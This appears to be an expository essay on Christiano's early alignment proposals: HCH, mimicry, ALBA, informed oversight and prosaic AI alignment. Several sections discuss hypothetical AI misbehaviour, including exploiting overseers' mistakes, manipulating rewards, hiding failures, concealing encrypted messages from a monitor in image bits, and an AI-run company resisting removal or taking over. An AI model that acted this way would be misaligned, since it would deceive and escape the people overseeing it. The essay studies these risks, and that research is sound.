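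People would train Arthur by asking the real Hugh to rate a random sample of the proposed actions. Arthur knows very little at first, so his advice is nearly useless and Hugh's ratings are about as good as they would be without it. As Arthur learns, his advice improves, and so do the ratings he learns from, because Hugh produces them with Arthur's help.

This works only if Hugh can tell good advice from bad. In a later, more concrete version, Christiano had an operator score a small sample of one algorithm's actions between −1 and 1, with a second algorithm available to rebut the first. He thought a rebuttal might undo some attacks, such as an attempt to deceive the operator, but that others would leave no chance for one, such as a threat or a hack that made the operator's computer register approval before the second algorithm could respond. He didn't know how well the scheme would resist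 these attacks once the algorithms were much smarter than their users.

Christiano's criterion for success was that an approval-directed agent should be able to do any task that people can automate, without needing many more resources and in a way that the operator is happy with. If an AI could design a rocket because that helped it to make paperclips, people should be able to use the same technology to get a rocket without side effects they would object to. As far as he knew, nobody had studied the bootstrapping process.

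### HCH

What would the bootstrapped overseer be like if every copy of Arthur predicted Hugh perfectly? Christiano gave this idealised case a name in *Humans consulting HCH*, which he posted on 29 January 2016. Hugh has a machine that answers questions. The machine answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. In symbols,

HCH(*q*) = Hugh's answer to *q* when he can put further questions to HCH.

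HCH appears on both sides, which is why the name, "humans consulting HCH", contains itself.

Suppose someone asks Hugh whether a town should build a bridge. He might ask the machine what the bridge would cost, how much traffic it would carry, what could make it collapse, who would lose by it and what else the town could do with the money. A copy of Hugh answers each of these, and each copy can ask five questions of its own. If this goes on for four levels below the first Hugh, the number of consultations is

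1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 781.

If each consultation takes an hour of work, and all the copies on a level work at the same time, the first Hugh can draw on 780 hours of his copies' work and still answer within about five hours. With ten levels below him, there are more than 12 million consultations. No one in the tree is cleverer than Hugh, so any extra ability HCH has must come from how Hugh divides up questions and combines the answers. Some problems may not divide up this way.

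The ideal version has no bottom level, which causes a logical problem. When Christiano republished *Humans Consulting HCH* in 2018, a commenter called cousin_it pointed out that the definition describes a fixed point of a process, and that the process probably has many fixed points, some of them weird. In the extreme case where Hugh simply repeated whatever the machine told him, any answer would fit the definition. A tree that stops after four levels avoids this problem, because the 625 people at the bottom have to answer without a machine.

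Christiano thought HCH was the best precise model anyone had of a person's "enlightened judgment", though he also called it "pretty problematic". HCH can't be built, so he defined buildable versions of it. In one, an algorithm P predicts what a human would say after consulting P. In another, which he called max-HCH, a reinforcement learner looks for the output that gets the highest score from a human who can consult that same learner. A third uses a prediction market.

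In max-HCH, a real person with a real assistant does the scoring. It would probably be better for a learner to maximise the score that the ideal HCH would give, which is essentially the abstract approval-direction of the previous section, but nobody can train a system on that score because nobody can find out what it would be.

None of these systems can be more capable than the predictor, learner or market inside it, and Christiano wrote that he didn't know whether they would be *as* capable. His intuition was that max-HCH probably could be, but that the other two were "much dicier". He was equally unsure whether the system would keep reflecting the human's judgment. A more guarded Hugh, who refuses to act on arguments he can't follow, makes the system safer but less capable. Christiano left open whether a prudent person could make it both safe and capable.

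### Act-based agents

Christiano grouped approval-directed agents with imitation learners, which do what their user would tell them to do, and "narrow" value learners, which do what their user would prefer them to do right now. He called all three act-based agents because they rely on people's short-term preferences about actions instead of their long-term goals.

Christiano admitted that he couldn't say exactly what "narrow" meant. A chess player can have preferences about a move (castling looks best), its effects (I don't want to lose the bishop), the result (I want to win), what follows from winning (I want people to respect my research team) and life in general. Narrower still are preferences about each step of thought that leads to the move. He didn't know where on this scale an agent becomes robust to errors, or where learning becomes practical.

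*Learn policies or goals?* responded to other researchers' objection that goals are easier to learn than good policies. Christiano imagined someone who had to earn the approval of an alien overseer. That person could watch the aliens, work out what they seem to want and help them get it. An approval-directed agent can do the same, so it should do at least about as well as an agent that only infers goals. It can also depart from its guess about the goal when it predicts that the overseer would object. Christiano answered the complaint that such an agent can never be wiser than its overseer by appealing to bootstrapping, which he called central to his optimism.

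Christiano claimed that act-based agents are robust, because an AI needs only the vaguest understanding of people to guess that its user wouldn't approve of being killed. He pictured the right behaviour as surrounded by a huge crater of good-enough behaviours, such as asking the user what to do and not manipulating them. An AI that landed anywhere in the crater would eventually reach the right behaviour, because people could keep correcting it.

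Yudkowsky disagreed, and Christiano recorded in a comment what the objection "seems to be". An AI that learns to predict a human looks for general rules, and it might settle on the rule that the human approves of whatever maximises expected utility, with a slightly wrong idea of what has utility. That rule could fit all the ordinary cases and still lead the AI to recommend killing the user in an unusual one.

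Christiano wrote that he was "not impressed". He argued that the rule makes an objectively bad prediction about the human, so what matters is how hard it is for the AI to notice that the prediction is bad, or at least uncertain. The prediction looks comically bad to a person, though he asked whether that is only because we are humans predicting other humans. He also said that his points didn't fully capture his position.

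Christiano's answer seems adequate for an AI that picks from roughly the range of ordinary human actions, since being near the right behaviour may well be enough. Ryan Carey, another commenter, saw that it might fail if the AI looks for the action with the highest predicted approval. Such an AI will tend to find errors in the prediction, as Arthur did with Hugh's mistakes. This objection is narrower than Yudkowsky's and harder to answer, because the AI could predict people very well on average and still be disastrously wrong about the one action it chooses.

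A participant in another discussion, about how to infer human values, was more worried about the people using the AI. The critic wrote that optimising short-term preferences is like "giving an ape access to a control panel for nuclear missiles", but allowed that it might be acceptable for a while. Christiano wasn't proposing it for much longer. He meant human involvement to last at most until society was perhaps ten or a hundred times more capable than when he was writing, by which time he expected all existing thinking about AI to be obsolete. But a careless user with a powerful AI could do a lot of damage before then.

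### Mimicry

An imitation learner seems safer than an approval-directed agent because it isn't searching for the action with the highest rating. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano considered a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do and does it. Such an AI wouldn't plan to take over the world unless its user would. He thought the obvious objections were weaker than they looked. One is that a person may be bad at the task, but the AI can then imitate a person who has help from another AI.

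The objection he took seriously involves a robot learning from a human who stacks blocks. The human succeeds 95% of the time, in about 3 seconds, and the pile collapses in the other 5%. The robot can stack the blocks too, but it needs 10 seconds. It can also knock the pile over just as the human does.

We want the robot to stack the blocks slowly. But the human never does that, so by many natural measures the best imitation is to fail every time. A robot that always fails does the same thing as the human in 5% of trials, while one that always stacks slowly never does. A common measure of the difference between two patterns of behaviour, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, gives the same result. If *r*(*x*) is the probability that the robot does *x*, and *h*(*x*) the probability that the human does, it is

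D = Σ *r*(*x*) ln [*r*(*x*) / *h*(*x*)].

For a robot that always fails, D = ln(1/0.05), or about 3. D is infinite if the robot has any chance of stacking slowly, because *h* is zero for slow stacking. Christiano called this a fundamental problem with no easy and principled solution. Imitators would not reliably do only what their users would do, and people wouldn't even want them to. He thought falling back on maximising a score was sensible, but it was worth spending some time trying to "fix" imitation.

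He proposed a fix in *Mimicry and meeting halfway*. The human should do the task in a way that the machine can copy. Hugh and Arthur both attempt it, and a third player, an AI called Eva, guesses who made each attempt. Arthur tries to pass for Hugh. Hugh tries to pass for Arthur, but he must always complete the task. In the block-stacking example, Hugh would slow down until he took 10 seconds. Arthur could then copy him, and Eva would have nothing to go on. (The game is a variation on generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces samples and another tries to tell them from real data.)

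People wouldn't have to play the game every time Arthur acts. Occasionally, the system stops before carrying out his action, and Hugh, who hasn't seen it, produces one of his own. Eva then guesses which action is whose. Arthur scores 1 if he fools her and −1 if he doesn't, and he always chooses as if the game were going to be played.

Only Hugh is trying to achieve anything in the outside world, so Christiano thought a carefully engineered catastrophe was much less likely. The drawback is that Arthur learns only what both of them can do in the same way. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, they have no shared way to cross a room, even though each can cross it. Hugh also has to understand how Eva tells them apart. The scheme again needs bootstrapping to get from this shared ability to everything Arthur can do, and Christiano was less sure it would work here than for approval-directed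 agents.

Even so, he now thought people should worry less that flexibility and safety were fundamentally at odds. In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, he compared his game with a 2004 method by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng, in which a program learns from an expert's demonstrations. He used a video game to show the difference. Suppose the human player sometimes collects a star but the AI can't learn to. Eva may then learn that whoever collects a star is human, and an AI that chases stars to fool her may end up with very few points. Christiano's remedy was for the human to look at what Eva had learned and stop collecting stars.

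By the end of this third post, the main remaining problem with mimicry was that copying someone is often harder than doing the task another way. Christiano noted that researchers were already working on this problem, and he didn't expect it to become radically harder as AI improved. This was a significant change from the first post. The solution is still incomplete, because someone has to find a method that both the human and the machine can use, and many tasks may not have one.

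Christiano liked imitation more than many safety researchers did, but he also supplied one of the arguments against trusting it. Cohen and Hutter (2025) trace this "Cartesian Demon Argument", as they call it, to Christiano in 2016, and it is one of the claims they set out to rebut in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*.

### One step at a time

Short posts made it easy to disagree with a single point. Yudkowsky and Carey could dispute the robustness of act-based agents without discussing HCH. The earlier discussion of stable self-improvement on MIRI's forum also focused on one point, and it made more progress than most arguments about AI do. Christiano argued that people could leave the problem to a human-level AI that shared their values, and Fallenstein doubted that they could get one they were justified in trusting.

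In the comments under *Trustworthy automated philosophy?*, Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that the main difficulty was getting an AI to pursue the right goals, but he was less convinced that research on self-modification would help. Fallenstein had also named two kinds of reasoning that proving theorems wouldn't test: coping with the discovery that the world isn't made of what one thought, and ceasing to treat oneself as separate from the world. According to Fallenstein, these examples made Yudkowsky change his view significantly. Christiano thought both were part of predicting the world well, and that ordinary methods could probably handle them.

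Fallenstein then passed on another disagreement from Yudkowsky, who expected AI systems to start improving themselves at a low level well before they reached human level, much as programmers already use compilers. Fallenstein thought this plausible but wasn't sure that it justified MIRI's current work, since a small protected layer that only humans could change might be enough. The theorem prover Milawa has a similar layer. It can replace its proof checker with one that accepts a more powerful language, provided it first has a proof that the new checker will accept only theorems the old one would have accepted. The code that makes the swap stays fixed, so no checker has to prove anything about the checkers that come after its successor, and the Löbian obstacle doesn't arise.

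Fallenstein doubted that such a design would suit an AI acting in the world, but wrote that MIRI should explore it if low-level self-improvement was a significant reason for studying self-reference. Christiano agreed that AI would probably automate most AI research tasks before it reached human level. By the end, all three had stated their differences fairly precisely, but none had adopted another's view.

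Short posts also made it easy for Christiano to change his mind, as he did about mimicry and about a safeguard in his bootstrapping scheme. He had recommended that a slightly less intelligent "watchdog" screen the advice an operator got from the main algorithms. He later removed it because the main algorithms might implicitly communicate with the watchdog, in which case people could infer little from its lower intelligence about whether they could rely on it. He remarked that this might be "a bad omen of surprises to come".

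Readers couldn't always tell what Christiano currently thought. In the Arbital copy of *Humans consulting HCH*, he used the phrase "much dicier" about whether the prediction and market versions would be as capable as what they were built from. In the version he republished in 2018, he wrote that they "probably can't" be. Both versions go back to the January 2016 post, and the later one doesn't mention the change. One commenter, summarising disagreements with both Christiano and MIRI, quoted a reply on Christiano's blog in which he said he had "become more pessimistic", but admitted not knowing what he had concluded since.

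The posts were also hard to find. *Elaborations on apprenticeship learning*, in which Christiano suggested studying how imitation degrades when a perfect copy is impossible, is on Arbital but isn't one of the 41 titles in the index. In a later LessWrong discussion, *Just Imitate Humans?*, a participant listed both of the main mimicry posts and several related pages on Arbital and Medium, but hadn't read them yet. Another participant replied to *Against mimicry*, arguing that a good enough predictor will learn whatever human skills it can, and that complaining that it doesn't simply solve the task is just wishing for safe AI. This objection might have been more useful to Christiano while he was still writing the series.

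Seeing the whole argument was harder still. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano gave a brief answer to the objection that people may be bad at a task and referred readers to two other posts for the details. *Learn policies or goals?* expresses his optimism about bootstrapping, but his doubts about whether the resulting systems would be capable enough, or would keep to the human's judgment, are in the post on HCH. As usual, he had stated the objections, but a reader who followed a single link from MIRI's forum could easily read the proposal without seeing them.

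## ALBA: a proposal with its weakest step marked

On 23 February 2016, Christiano posted an essay on Medium that turned bootstrapping into an explicit training procedure. He called it ALBA, for "algorithm learning by bootstrapped approval-maximization". In the essay, he described the procedure, argued that it would be safe, and identified where that argument breaks down.

Christiano wanted a method for making safe versions of whatever AI other people were building. In a set of slides, *Scalable AI control* (2017), he called the existing system the "benchmark" and the safe version its "aligned analog". The analog should be nearly as efficient as the benchmark, and remain so as the underlying learning methods improve. Developers would then gain little by neglecting safety. Without such analogs, they would have a reason to skimp on alignment, and society would face a legal and political problem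 whose difficulty depended on how close researchers had come to building them.

### The procedure

ALBA starts with a human, B₀, and alternates between two operations:

Aₙ = a fast learner of limited capacity, trained on rewards from Bₙ₋₁

Bₙ = many runs of Aₙ, working together with an external memory

In ALBA, a human rewards the actions of A₁, a reinforcement learner that is less capable than the human but much faster. Many runs of A₁, which can store results and pass them to one another, make up B₁. B₁ is slow, but it should make better decisions than A₁ alone. B₁ then supplies the rewards for A₂, which learns to do much of what B₁ can do at roughly A₁'s speed. Many runs of A₂ make up B₂, and so on. Christiano later named the step from Aₙ to Bₙ "capability amplification", and the step from Bₙ to Aₙ₊₁ is distillation.

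Christiano illustrated amplification with a question about chemistry. Suppose an agent, A, can't work out on its own whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water. A person can ask A how to measure solubility, and A answers that you measure how much of the substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. The person then asks how much of each dissolves in a litre, and A answers 360 grams of salt and 2 kilograms of sugar. From this the person concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble. Distillation would then train a new agent to answer such questions directly, and that agent could serve as the assistant for harder ones.

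It's much less clear that every task breaks up this way. Christiano's own test case, which he thought sounded hard, was to have copies of a person who has never encountered calculus write a very good textbook on general relativity, with each copy working for only one day. No copy has time to understand the theory, so the understanding would have to be spread across many of them, yet together they would have to write individual sentences that explain it correctly.

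Each learner's capacity is limited because a learner smarter than its overseer could fool it. A₁ must stay weaker than the human. A₂ can be stronger than A₁ only because its overseer, B₁, is stronger than the human alone, and A₂ must stay weaker than B₁. If the learning method is powerful enough to produce a learner stronger than its overseer, the developers have to limit it.

The learners also have to manage with few rewards, because the overseers are slow. Suppose that B₁ makes a thousand calls to A₁ each time it rates an action. If it rated everything A₂ did during training, nearly all the computing power would go on ratings. Christiano therefore relied on semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the overseer rates only a small share of the actions and the learner has to estimate the ratings of the rest. In 2017 he gave figures that he would be happy with:

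extra cost = 10% + (0.01% × 1,000) = 20%.

The first 10% is for the extra training needed to learn the rewards and behave reliably. The term in brackets is for an overseer that takes a thousand times as much computation to run as the learner but rates only one action in ten thousand. Training a series of agents would add to the total, but if each took only a fifth as long to train as its successor, all the earlier agents together would add 25% to the training time of the last (0.2 + 0.04 + 0.008 + …).

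Christiano suspected that a practical version would replace the series with a single agent that helps to define its own rewards as it learns. This is more efficient, but it risks a serious failure in which the agent manipulates its rewards so that they encourage further manipulation. To prevent this, the human would sometimes have to judge without the agent's help, or with help from an older version, which brings back part of the series.

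### Two lemmas

Christiano's argument that ALBA would be safe depends on two lemmas. The oversight lemma is that an aligned overseer will train an aligned learner, provided the overseer is more capable than the learner. The bootstrapping lemma is that amplification preserves alignment, so if a fast agent is aligned, the larger system made of many runs of it is too.

Together the two lemmas give a proof by induction. The human is aligned with their own wishes, so by the oversight lemma A₁ is aligned. By the bootstrapping lemma, B₁ is aligned too. B₁ is also more capable than A₂, so the oversight lemma applies again, and the argument can continue for any number of levels. No human has to understand A₁₀ directly, as long as B₉ does.

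Christiano had proved neither lemma. A year later he wrote that he had not yet formalised his claims about the scheme and that a complete formalisation might be impossible. The bootstrapping lemma has some intuitive appeal, since every part of B₁ is trying only to help. But well-meaning people often produce bad results together. Yudkowsky later objected, in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, that a small agent's alignment covers only what that agent understands.

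Christiano marked the oversight lemma as the broken step. An overseer can be more capable than a learner in general and still miss something the learner has detected. The learner can then exploit the overseer's errors, as Arthur could exploit Hugh's, by picking the highest-rated action. In ALBA, this can happen at every level of the series. Limiting the learner's capacity helps, but the lemma requires an overseer that has all the relevant information the learner has, which is a much stronger condition than being smarter.

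That may seem odd, because B₁ consists of many runs of an agent much like A₂. Christiano explained the gap in a later LessWrong discussion. Training adjusts a network's parameters a huge number of times, which can give the network a lot of knowledge that nobody wrote down. The overseer could study the same data and look for the same patterns, but its explicit reasoning isn't guaranteed to recover everything the network learned.

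### Informed oversight

ALBA lacks a solution to the problem of informed oversight, which is how to give an overseer enough insight into an agent's reasoning to judge its actions correctly.

MIRI took up the question within months, making informed oversight one of eight machine learning topics in its second research programme. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) credited the problem to Christiano and used a program that writes novels to show that some bad actions are easier to carry out than to detect. The program may be much less intelligent than the person judging it, but it can copy an existing novel and reword it just enough to defeat a text search, and the judge won't know unless someone compares the two books.

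In a stranger example, system A draws pictures of cats, and system B has to make sure that A isn't sending secret messages to system C. A can hide a message in the least significant bits of the image, which ought to be random. If A encrypts the message with C's public key, and only C has the private key, those bits still look random. B can be far more intelligent than A and still have no effective way of telling whether a picture contains a message. This is a serious problem for the oversight lemma, because B can't solve it by thinking more about the picture and needs to know how A produced it.

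Christiano suggested having the agent produce an action *a* together with a report *r* to help the overseer evaluate it. If the action is writing a novel, the report might list the books the novel draws on. Taylor and colleagues saw no obvious general answer to what a report should contain. A list of books exposes plagiarism but not hidden messages, and a report designed to expose either one would miss an offence that nobody had thought of.

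The agent also needs a reason to report honestly. In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, William Saunders considered an agent that maximises the overseer's rating of its action plus a measure of how informative its explanation is. This goes wrong when a good explanation would lower the rating. Suppose a copied novel gets 10 if the overseer thinks it is original and 2 if the overseer learns the truth, and an honest report earns a bonus of 5. The agent gets 7 for copying and confessing, and 10 for copying and keeping quiet. With a bonus larger than 8, confessing would score higher, but somebody still has to measure how informative the report is, which is hard without knowing what it leaves out.

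A reader on LessWrong said they had never understood why the problem mattered, since it didn't seem very important for an AI to create original art. They suggested that the overseer could simply give a low rating to anything it didn't understand. Christiano replied that this would make the agent uncompetitive. An action may work reliably for reasons that are hard to discover, and a cautious overseer would never allow it. By the time amplification had produced an overseer that understood the action, rival systems would have moved on to more sophisticated actions.

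If the overseer instead rewards whatever seems to turn out well, the AI can earn rewards by hiding failures. For example, an AI that protects a computer network would get a high reward whenever there's no sign of an attack, whether it prevented attacks or made sure that nobody saw them. This is a better example than the plagiarised novel because it makes clear what people could lose. It also shows that the problem comes partly from Christiano's demand that safe AI keep up with unsafe AI. Someone willing to accept a weaker system could adopt the reader's solution, at least in part, although an overseer can't always tell which consequences of an action it has failed to understand.

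Christiano later tried to define precisely what makes an overseer sufficiently informed. In *Towards formalizing universality*, he described "ascription universality", a property that a question-answering system has if it is better informed than any particular simpler computation. Suppose an overseer has this property and an agent picks action *a*₁ over *a*₂ because the overseer rates it higher. We trust the overseer's judgment over the agent's and our own, so we should also believe *a*₁ is better. The oversight lemma would then hold. But defining the property doesn't show that any real overseer has it, and Christiano thought the success of iterated amplification probably depended on whether large enough teams of humans could carry out reasoning of any complexity.

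### How errors grow

The induction also assumes that each agent is either aligned or not. A real agent might fail only rarely, but amplification can multiply those failures.

Suppose, for illustration, that A₁ gives a harmful answer once in a million calls, that each amplified system calls the agent below it ten times, and that one harmful answer is enough to spoil the result. B₁ then fails at most ten times in a million. If A₂ learns to match B₁, failures included, B₂ fails at most a hundred times in a million. The limit is a thousand for B₃ and ten thousand, or 1%, for B₄. If training each new agent after A₁ adds another failure per million, the limit for B₄ rises only slightly, to about 1.1%.

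These are upper limits. Someone may notice a harmful answer before it does damage, and many wrong answers don't matter. But ten calls is very few. Christiano imagined a person consulting the agent thousands of times in an hour, and with a thousand calls per level the limit reaches 100% after two levels. So a tiny error rate at the start doesn't guarantee a low one later unless the system catches errors along the way.

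The danger is greatest if each new agent imitates the one above it. Christiano pointed out that learning from rewards offers some protection. If ratings run from 0 to 1 and an overseer gives a nonsensical rating 1% of the time, the average rating of an action changes by at most 0.01, so the agent will still avoid anything the overseer usually rates as terrible. But if the overseer always fails on the same kind of action, rather than at random, the average rating of that action will be wrong, and the agent can learn to exploit the mistake.

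In October 2016, Christiano proposed a way to bring the error rate back down. Three copies of an agent discuss a decision, each proposes an action, and they vote on which proposals they approve of. If each copy has a small, independent probability ε of being bad, the probability that at least two are bad is about 3ε². If ε is one in a million, that is three in a trillion. The chance of a failure in ten calls to such a trio would be at most about three in a hundred billion, so the vote would reduce errors far more than amplification increased them.

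That best case assumes that the two good copies can recognise each other's good proposals. In ordinary computing, engineers can run a calculation three times and take the majority answer because there is only one correct answer. Christiano imagined a question with 99 good answers and one bad one, where each copy picks an answer at random. If the copies can't tell good from bad, voting doesn't help and the error rate stays at 1%. The scheme also requires the copies to be about equally clever. If one bad copy can persuade the others, using three copies raises the risk from ε to about 3ε, the chance that at least one of them is bad.

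A commenter on the post pointed out that voting makes things worse on any question the agent usually gets wrong. For example, if each of three copies has a 90% chance of failing, at least two will fail about 97% of the time. Christiano treated such questions as a separate problem. He thought it "quite plausible but definitely not a sure thing" that amplification and voting could together make a system both more capable and more reliable. If they couldn't, he wrote, cascading failures might well prevent anyone from building a powerful aligned agent out of weak ones.

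### The code

Christiano also wrote ALBA as a program, which forced him to be precise about how the parts fit together. In the notes to the repository, *alba*, he said that the system was theoretical for now and had "a number of deal-breaking problems". It definitely wouldn't be aligned, he said, if anyone used it with powerful AI. He said that either he would fix these problems in the long run or it would become clear that ALBA was unworkable.

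The code uses stand-ins for the parts that would need powerful AI. The human is whoever is at the keyboard. In the only version that runs without a real learning algorithm, the "learner" memorises what the user does and asks the user whenever it meets a new situation. Christiano implied that users would struggle to get it to do anything. The code marks known faults "TODO" where something needs improvement and "FIXME" where something will fail. When Christiano added the three-way vote, he announced that one issue had moved from "FIXME" to "TODO".

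The slides have the same tone. The function that is supposed to return the finished AI is named "hopefully_aligned_agent". After outlining the scheme, Christiano included a slide headed "Many problems to solve", where he listed reliable learning, learning from few rewards, and getting a human and an agent with extra time to outperform the agent alone while staying aligned. He added that more work would be needed to extend the scheme beyond model-free reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns what to do without planning from an explicit model of the world.

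Even so, in March 2017 Christiano thought there was "a very good chance, perhaps as high as 50%," that the basic strategy could eventually train safe, state-of-the-art agents of this kind. This is compatible with his pessimism about the code, which was only a draft. But the estimate seems high for a scheme whose central lemma was still unproven, and he said the largest technical uncertainty was whether the agents could be made robust enough.

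### "Aligned" at what capacity?

In *ALBA: can you be "aligned" at increased "capacity"?*, Stuart Armstrong disputed the idea that both lemmas depend on. He thought ALBA was good in practice but confused in principle, because he didn't believe that "aligned" meant anything apart from a level of capacity.

Christiano asked readers to imagine a reward function *r* that matches human happiness perfectly in ordinary circumstances, and in a few unusual ones that people have thought to test. The human trains A₁, B₁ trains A₂, and so on, and at best the successive reward functions approach *r*. Eventually some agent Aₙ is powerful enough to take over. Its overseer, Bₙ₋₁, has no reason to stop it, because it has the same objective. Aₙ then pushes the world into circumstances that nobody tested and maximises *r* there, probably with disastrous results.

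No agent's goals drifted in this story. One could say the trouble began with Aₙ, with A₁, or with the human who never thought about extreme cases. The same reward function was safe for a weak agent and deadly for a strong one, so Armstrong saw no sense in which the series stayed aligned as its capacity grew.

Christiano agreed that his abstractions were a likely place for the approach to break down. But he used "aligned" to mean that an agent is trying its best to do what we want, for every input it might receive and with whatever competence it has, rather than that it has the right reward function. If Bₙ₋₁ gives its successor the goal *r*, and humans can plainly see that maximising *r* is against their interests, then Bₙ₋₁ has failed to do what we want. It should have told its successor to leave humans in control.

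Armstrong answered that the core problem was establishing what humans really want in exotic circumstances, especially since humans are so easy to manipulate. He asked whether this was any easier than assuming that the first AI had the right values. Christiano replied that he didn't know what Armstrong really wanted even in ordinary circumstances, but could still try to help him get it, and could do so even if Armstrong were an alien. He conceded that a trained system that is trying to help might "generalize catastrophically" to unfamiliar situations. Armstrong said that this probably summed up his whole objection.

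By then Christiano and Armstrong disagreed less than it had seemed. Christiano considered bad generalisation a general machine learning problem that can occur even when the reward function is correct, and he wanted to address it separately from reward design. Armstrong thought the two problems couldn't be separated so neatly, since ALBA would be needlessly complicated if nothing were wrong with the reward function.

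Christiano had the stronger argument about what "aligned" means, since we can say that a child is trying to help without specifying how capable the child is. But his definition doesn't make Armstrong's scenario any less likely. An overseer that understands why *r* is dangerous and passes it on anyway is misaligned in Christiano's sense, but one that doesn't understand may be doing its best, and the disaster still happens. Another commenter thought this was the normal case, and that the reward would conflict with human interests in ways people would notice only after the damage was done.

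Another reply in the thread gives a different reason to doubt Armstrong's story. ALBA agents, like MONA agents, try to maximise only the next rating, so their foresight has to come from the overseer. In circumstances the overseer doesn't understand, such an agent should be incompetent rather than skilfully destructive. That makes a long, secret campaign to seize power less likely, but the agent could still take a single disastrous action that the overseer wrongly rates highly.

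### Plausible steps

Jessica Taylor, the first-named author of MIRI's machine-learning agenda, later assessed ALBA in *Current thoughts on Paul Christano’s research agenda*, written when Taylor was not employed at MIRI. Taylor liked that Christiano "goes for the throat" by offering a strategy for the whole alignment problem, whereas agent foundations was a list of research questions about strategy. Taylor also wrote that ALBA had significantly improved Taylor's conceptual understanding of alignment.

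But Taylor found it hard to know what to do next. It was plausible that amplification would work, that people could solve informed oversight, and that "red teams" could find the inputs on which an agent would misbehave. Taylor argued that people who find a claim plausible usually lack a detailed model of why it would be true, and that without such a model it's hard to construct a proof. For example, no one had a theory of reasoners with limited computing power under which a scheme like HCH works. Analysing amplification formally would require that theory, and then evidence that humans are reasoners of that kind.

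Taylor also thought ALBA covered too little, because it could produce safe versions of systems that get their abilities from learning, but not of systems that rely on search or logic in ways that are hard to learn. Christiano answered that learning was the main component of powerful AI at the time and that it posed much harder safety problems than the alternatives. Later developments have supported the first claim.

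Christiano was more optimistic than Taylor about theory, and thought researchers could analyse all three components without first working out how limited reasoners think. He didn't expect a formal proof of amplification, but hoped for an argument from plausible assumptions about the world, supported by very good evidence. This was less than Fallenstein had wanted, which was something close to formal proof for the most critical steps. Christiano expected to make many more changes to the approach, but he had "strong intuitions" that it was workable, and that even if it failed he would have learned something substantial.

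## "Prosaic AI alignment" and the use of probabilities

ALBA was a way to make safe versions of learning systems, so it was only worth developing if powerful AI might come from such systems. In "Prosaic AI alignment", posted on 19 November 2016, Christiano argued that it might. He used "prosaic AGI" to mean an artificial general intelligence that can replicate human behaviour but is built without qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works. Scaling up the learning methods of 2016 would be one way to build it.

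"Prosaic AI alignment" argues that prosaic AGI is possible, and that if people built it, they wouldn't know how to align it and wouldn't learn how by building it. It also argues that researchers can already do useful work on the problem, and concludes that aligning prosaic AGI should probably be the largest focus of alignment research.

### More than 10%

Christiano thought there was "a reasonable chance (>10%)" that people would build prosaic AGI, and he saw no convincing argument against it. Over the previous thirty years, learning algorithms with lots of data and computing power had done surprisingly well compared with methods that require people to understand how to think.

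Christiano supported this with a thought experiment about someone in 1990 who is made to describe a specific design for an AGI. He thought this person could easily have put 10–20% of their probability on what he now called prosaic AGI, and could have put 20–40% on it if asked what AGI would look like if it needed no new ideas. So the idea wasn't just a product of the excitement about deep learning in 2016.

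Taken literally, these ranges imply the stronger claim that there is about a one-half chance that AGI needs no new ideas, if everything in Christiano's cluster would also have counted as prosaic in 1990. In that case, the second figure multiplied by this chance should equal the first. Christiano probably didn't intend this calculation, since someone who has to name a concrete design can only name what they can already imagine.

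The obvious objection is that general intelligence needs ideas nobody has had yet. Christiano had some sympathy with this, having earlier thought it "highly improbable" that deep learning would be enough. In the 2016 essay he argued only that nobody could be confident the objection was right. A bigger difficulty is that "qualitatively new" has no clear test, so two people could disagree about whether the same finished system was prosaic.

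### A company with no people in it

Christiano expected people to train a superhuman prosaic AGI by reinforcement learning, because he thought other methods would need new ideas to surpass human performance. As an example, he imagined a "decentralized autonomous organization", a company that an AI runs to maximise profit. It could produce goods more cheaply than human companies and be better at extortion, manipulation and influencing governments.

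While such companies are weak, the law can restrain them, and shareholders who control the hardware and the reward can collect the profits. Neither is true once the companies are much more powerful than their owners and the police. Christiano had used a similar example in 2014, in a document he later abridged as *The Steering Problem* (2018). In that example, the company might spread around the world, pay people to protect it and make moral appeals for equal treatment, until nobody could uproot it even though it no longer served anyone's interests.

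Christiano argued that if people agreed to keep such systems tightly restricted, anyone who broke the agreement would gain an economic advantage, and a few defectors with very powerful AI might overtake an honest majority. He compared the situation to nuclear weapons and thought people could probably handle it, but that the risk would be higher if AI progress were very fast or the political situation tense. He saw few ways for humanity to ruin its future permanently, so he was "extremely unhappy" to accept a significant risk of one.

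A commenter on the republished essay challenged the claim that there is no way to use reinforcement learning to implement human wishes. The commenter argued that a trained agent doesn't necessarily want reward, but that reward changes how the agent thinks, so well-chosen rewards might produce a mind that does what people wish. Christiano agreed that training need not produce an agent that is trying to get reward. But he wrote that there was a "huge gap" between saying that rewards have unpredictable effects and knowing which rewards have the effects you want. The commenter then realised that Christiano had meant only that nobody knew how to do this, and agreed with him.

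Christiano's test was whether people could write the code. In 2016, someone could write a reinforcement learning program and say that it might become superhuman with enough computing power and adjustment. The essay mentions two appealing approaches to alignment, but nobody knew how to write a program for either. OpenAI's work on human preferences, published the following year, weakened this premise somewhat by providing working code for training an agent on a reward that people couldn't write down, though only for work that people can judge.

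### What building it would teach

Many people would reply that researchers can solve the problem when they have the AI in front of them. Christiano accepted that they would then have experimental data, know which approach had worked, and have learned, surprisingly, that no new ideas were needed to build it. He thought this might make alignment research several times more efficient, but wouldn't take researchers from having no idea how to proceed to understanding the problem.

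This is partly true by definition. If a system involves no new ideas about intelligence, building it can't reveal any. But a system can be surprising even when the method behind it is familiar. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, learned a good deal about what people value by being trained to predict text. This is useful for alignment because an overseer could use such a model to work out which consequences of a plan a person would want to hear about. Nobody could have run experiments on this in 2016. Christiano's premise seems right if it means that having the AI doesn't solve the problem, but he probably underestimated how much people would learn along the way.

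### A limit on the cost of ignorance

Christiano argued that the problem of aligning prosaic AGI was nearly as tractable in 2016 as it would be once such AGI existed. The alignment proposals of the time depended only weakly on details such as a network's architecture or training method. He added that finding a plausible approach for any choice of these details would already be a big accomplishment.

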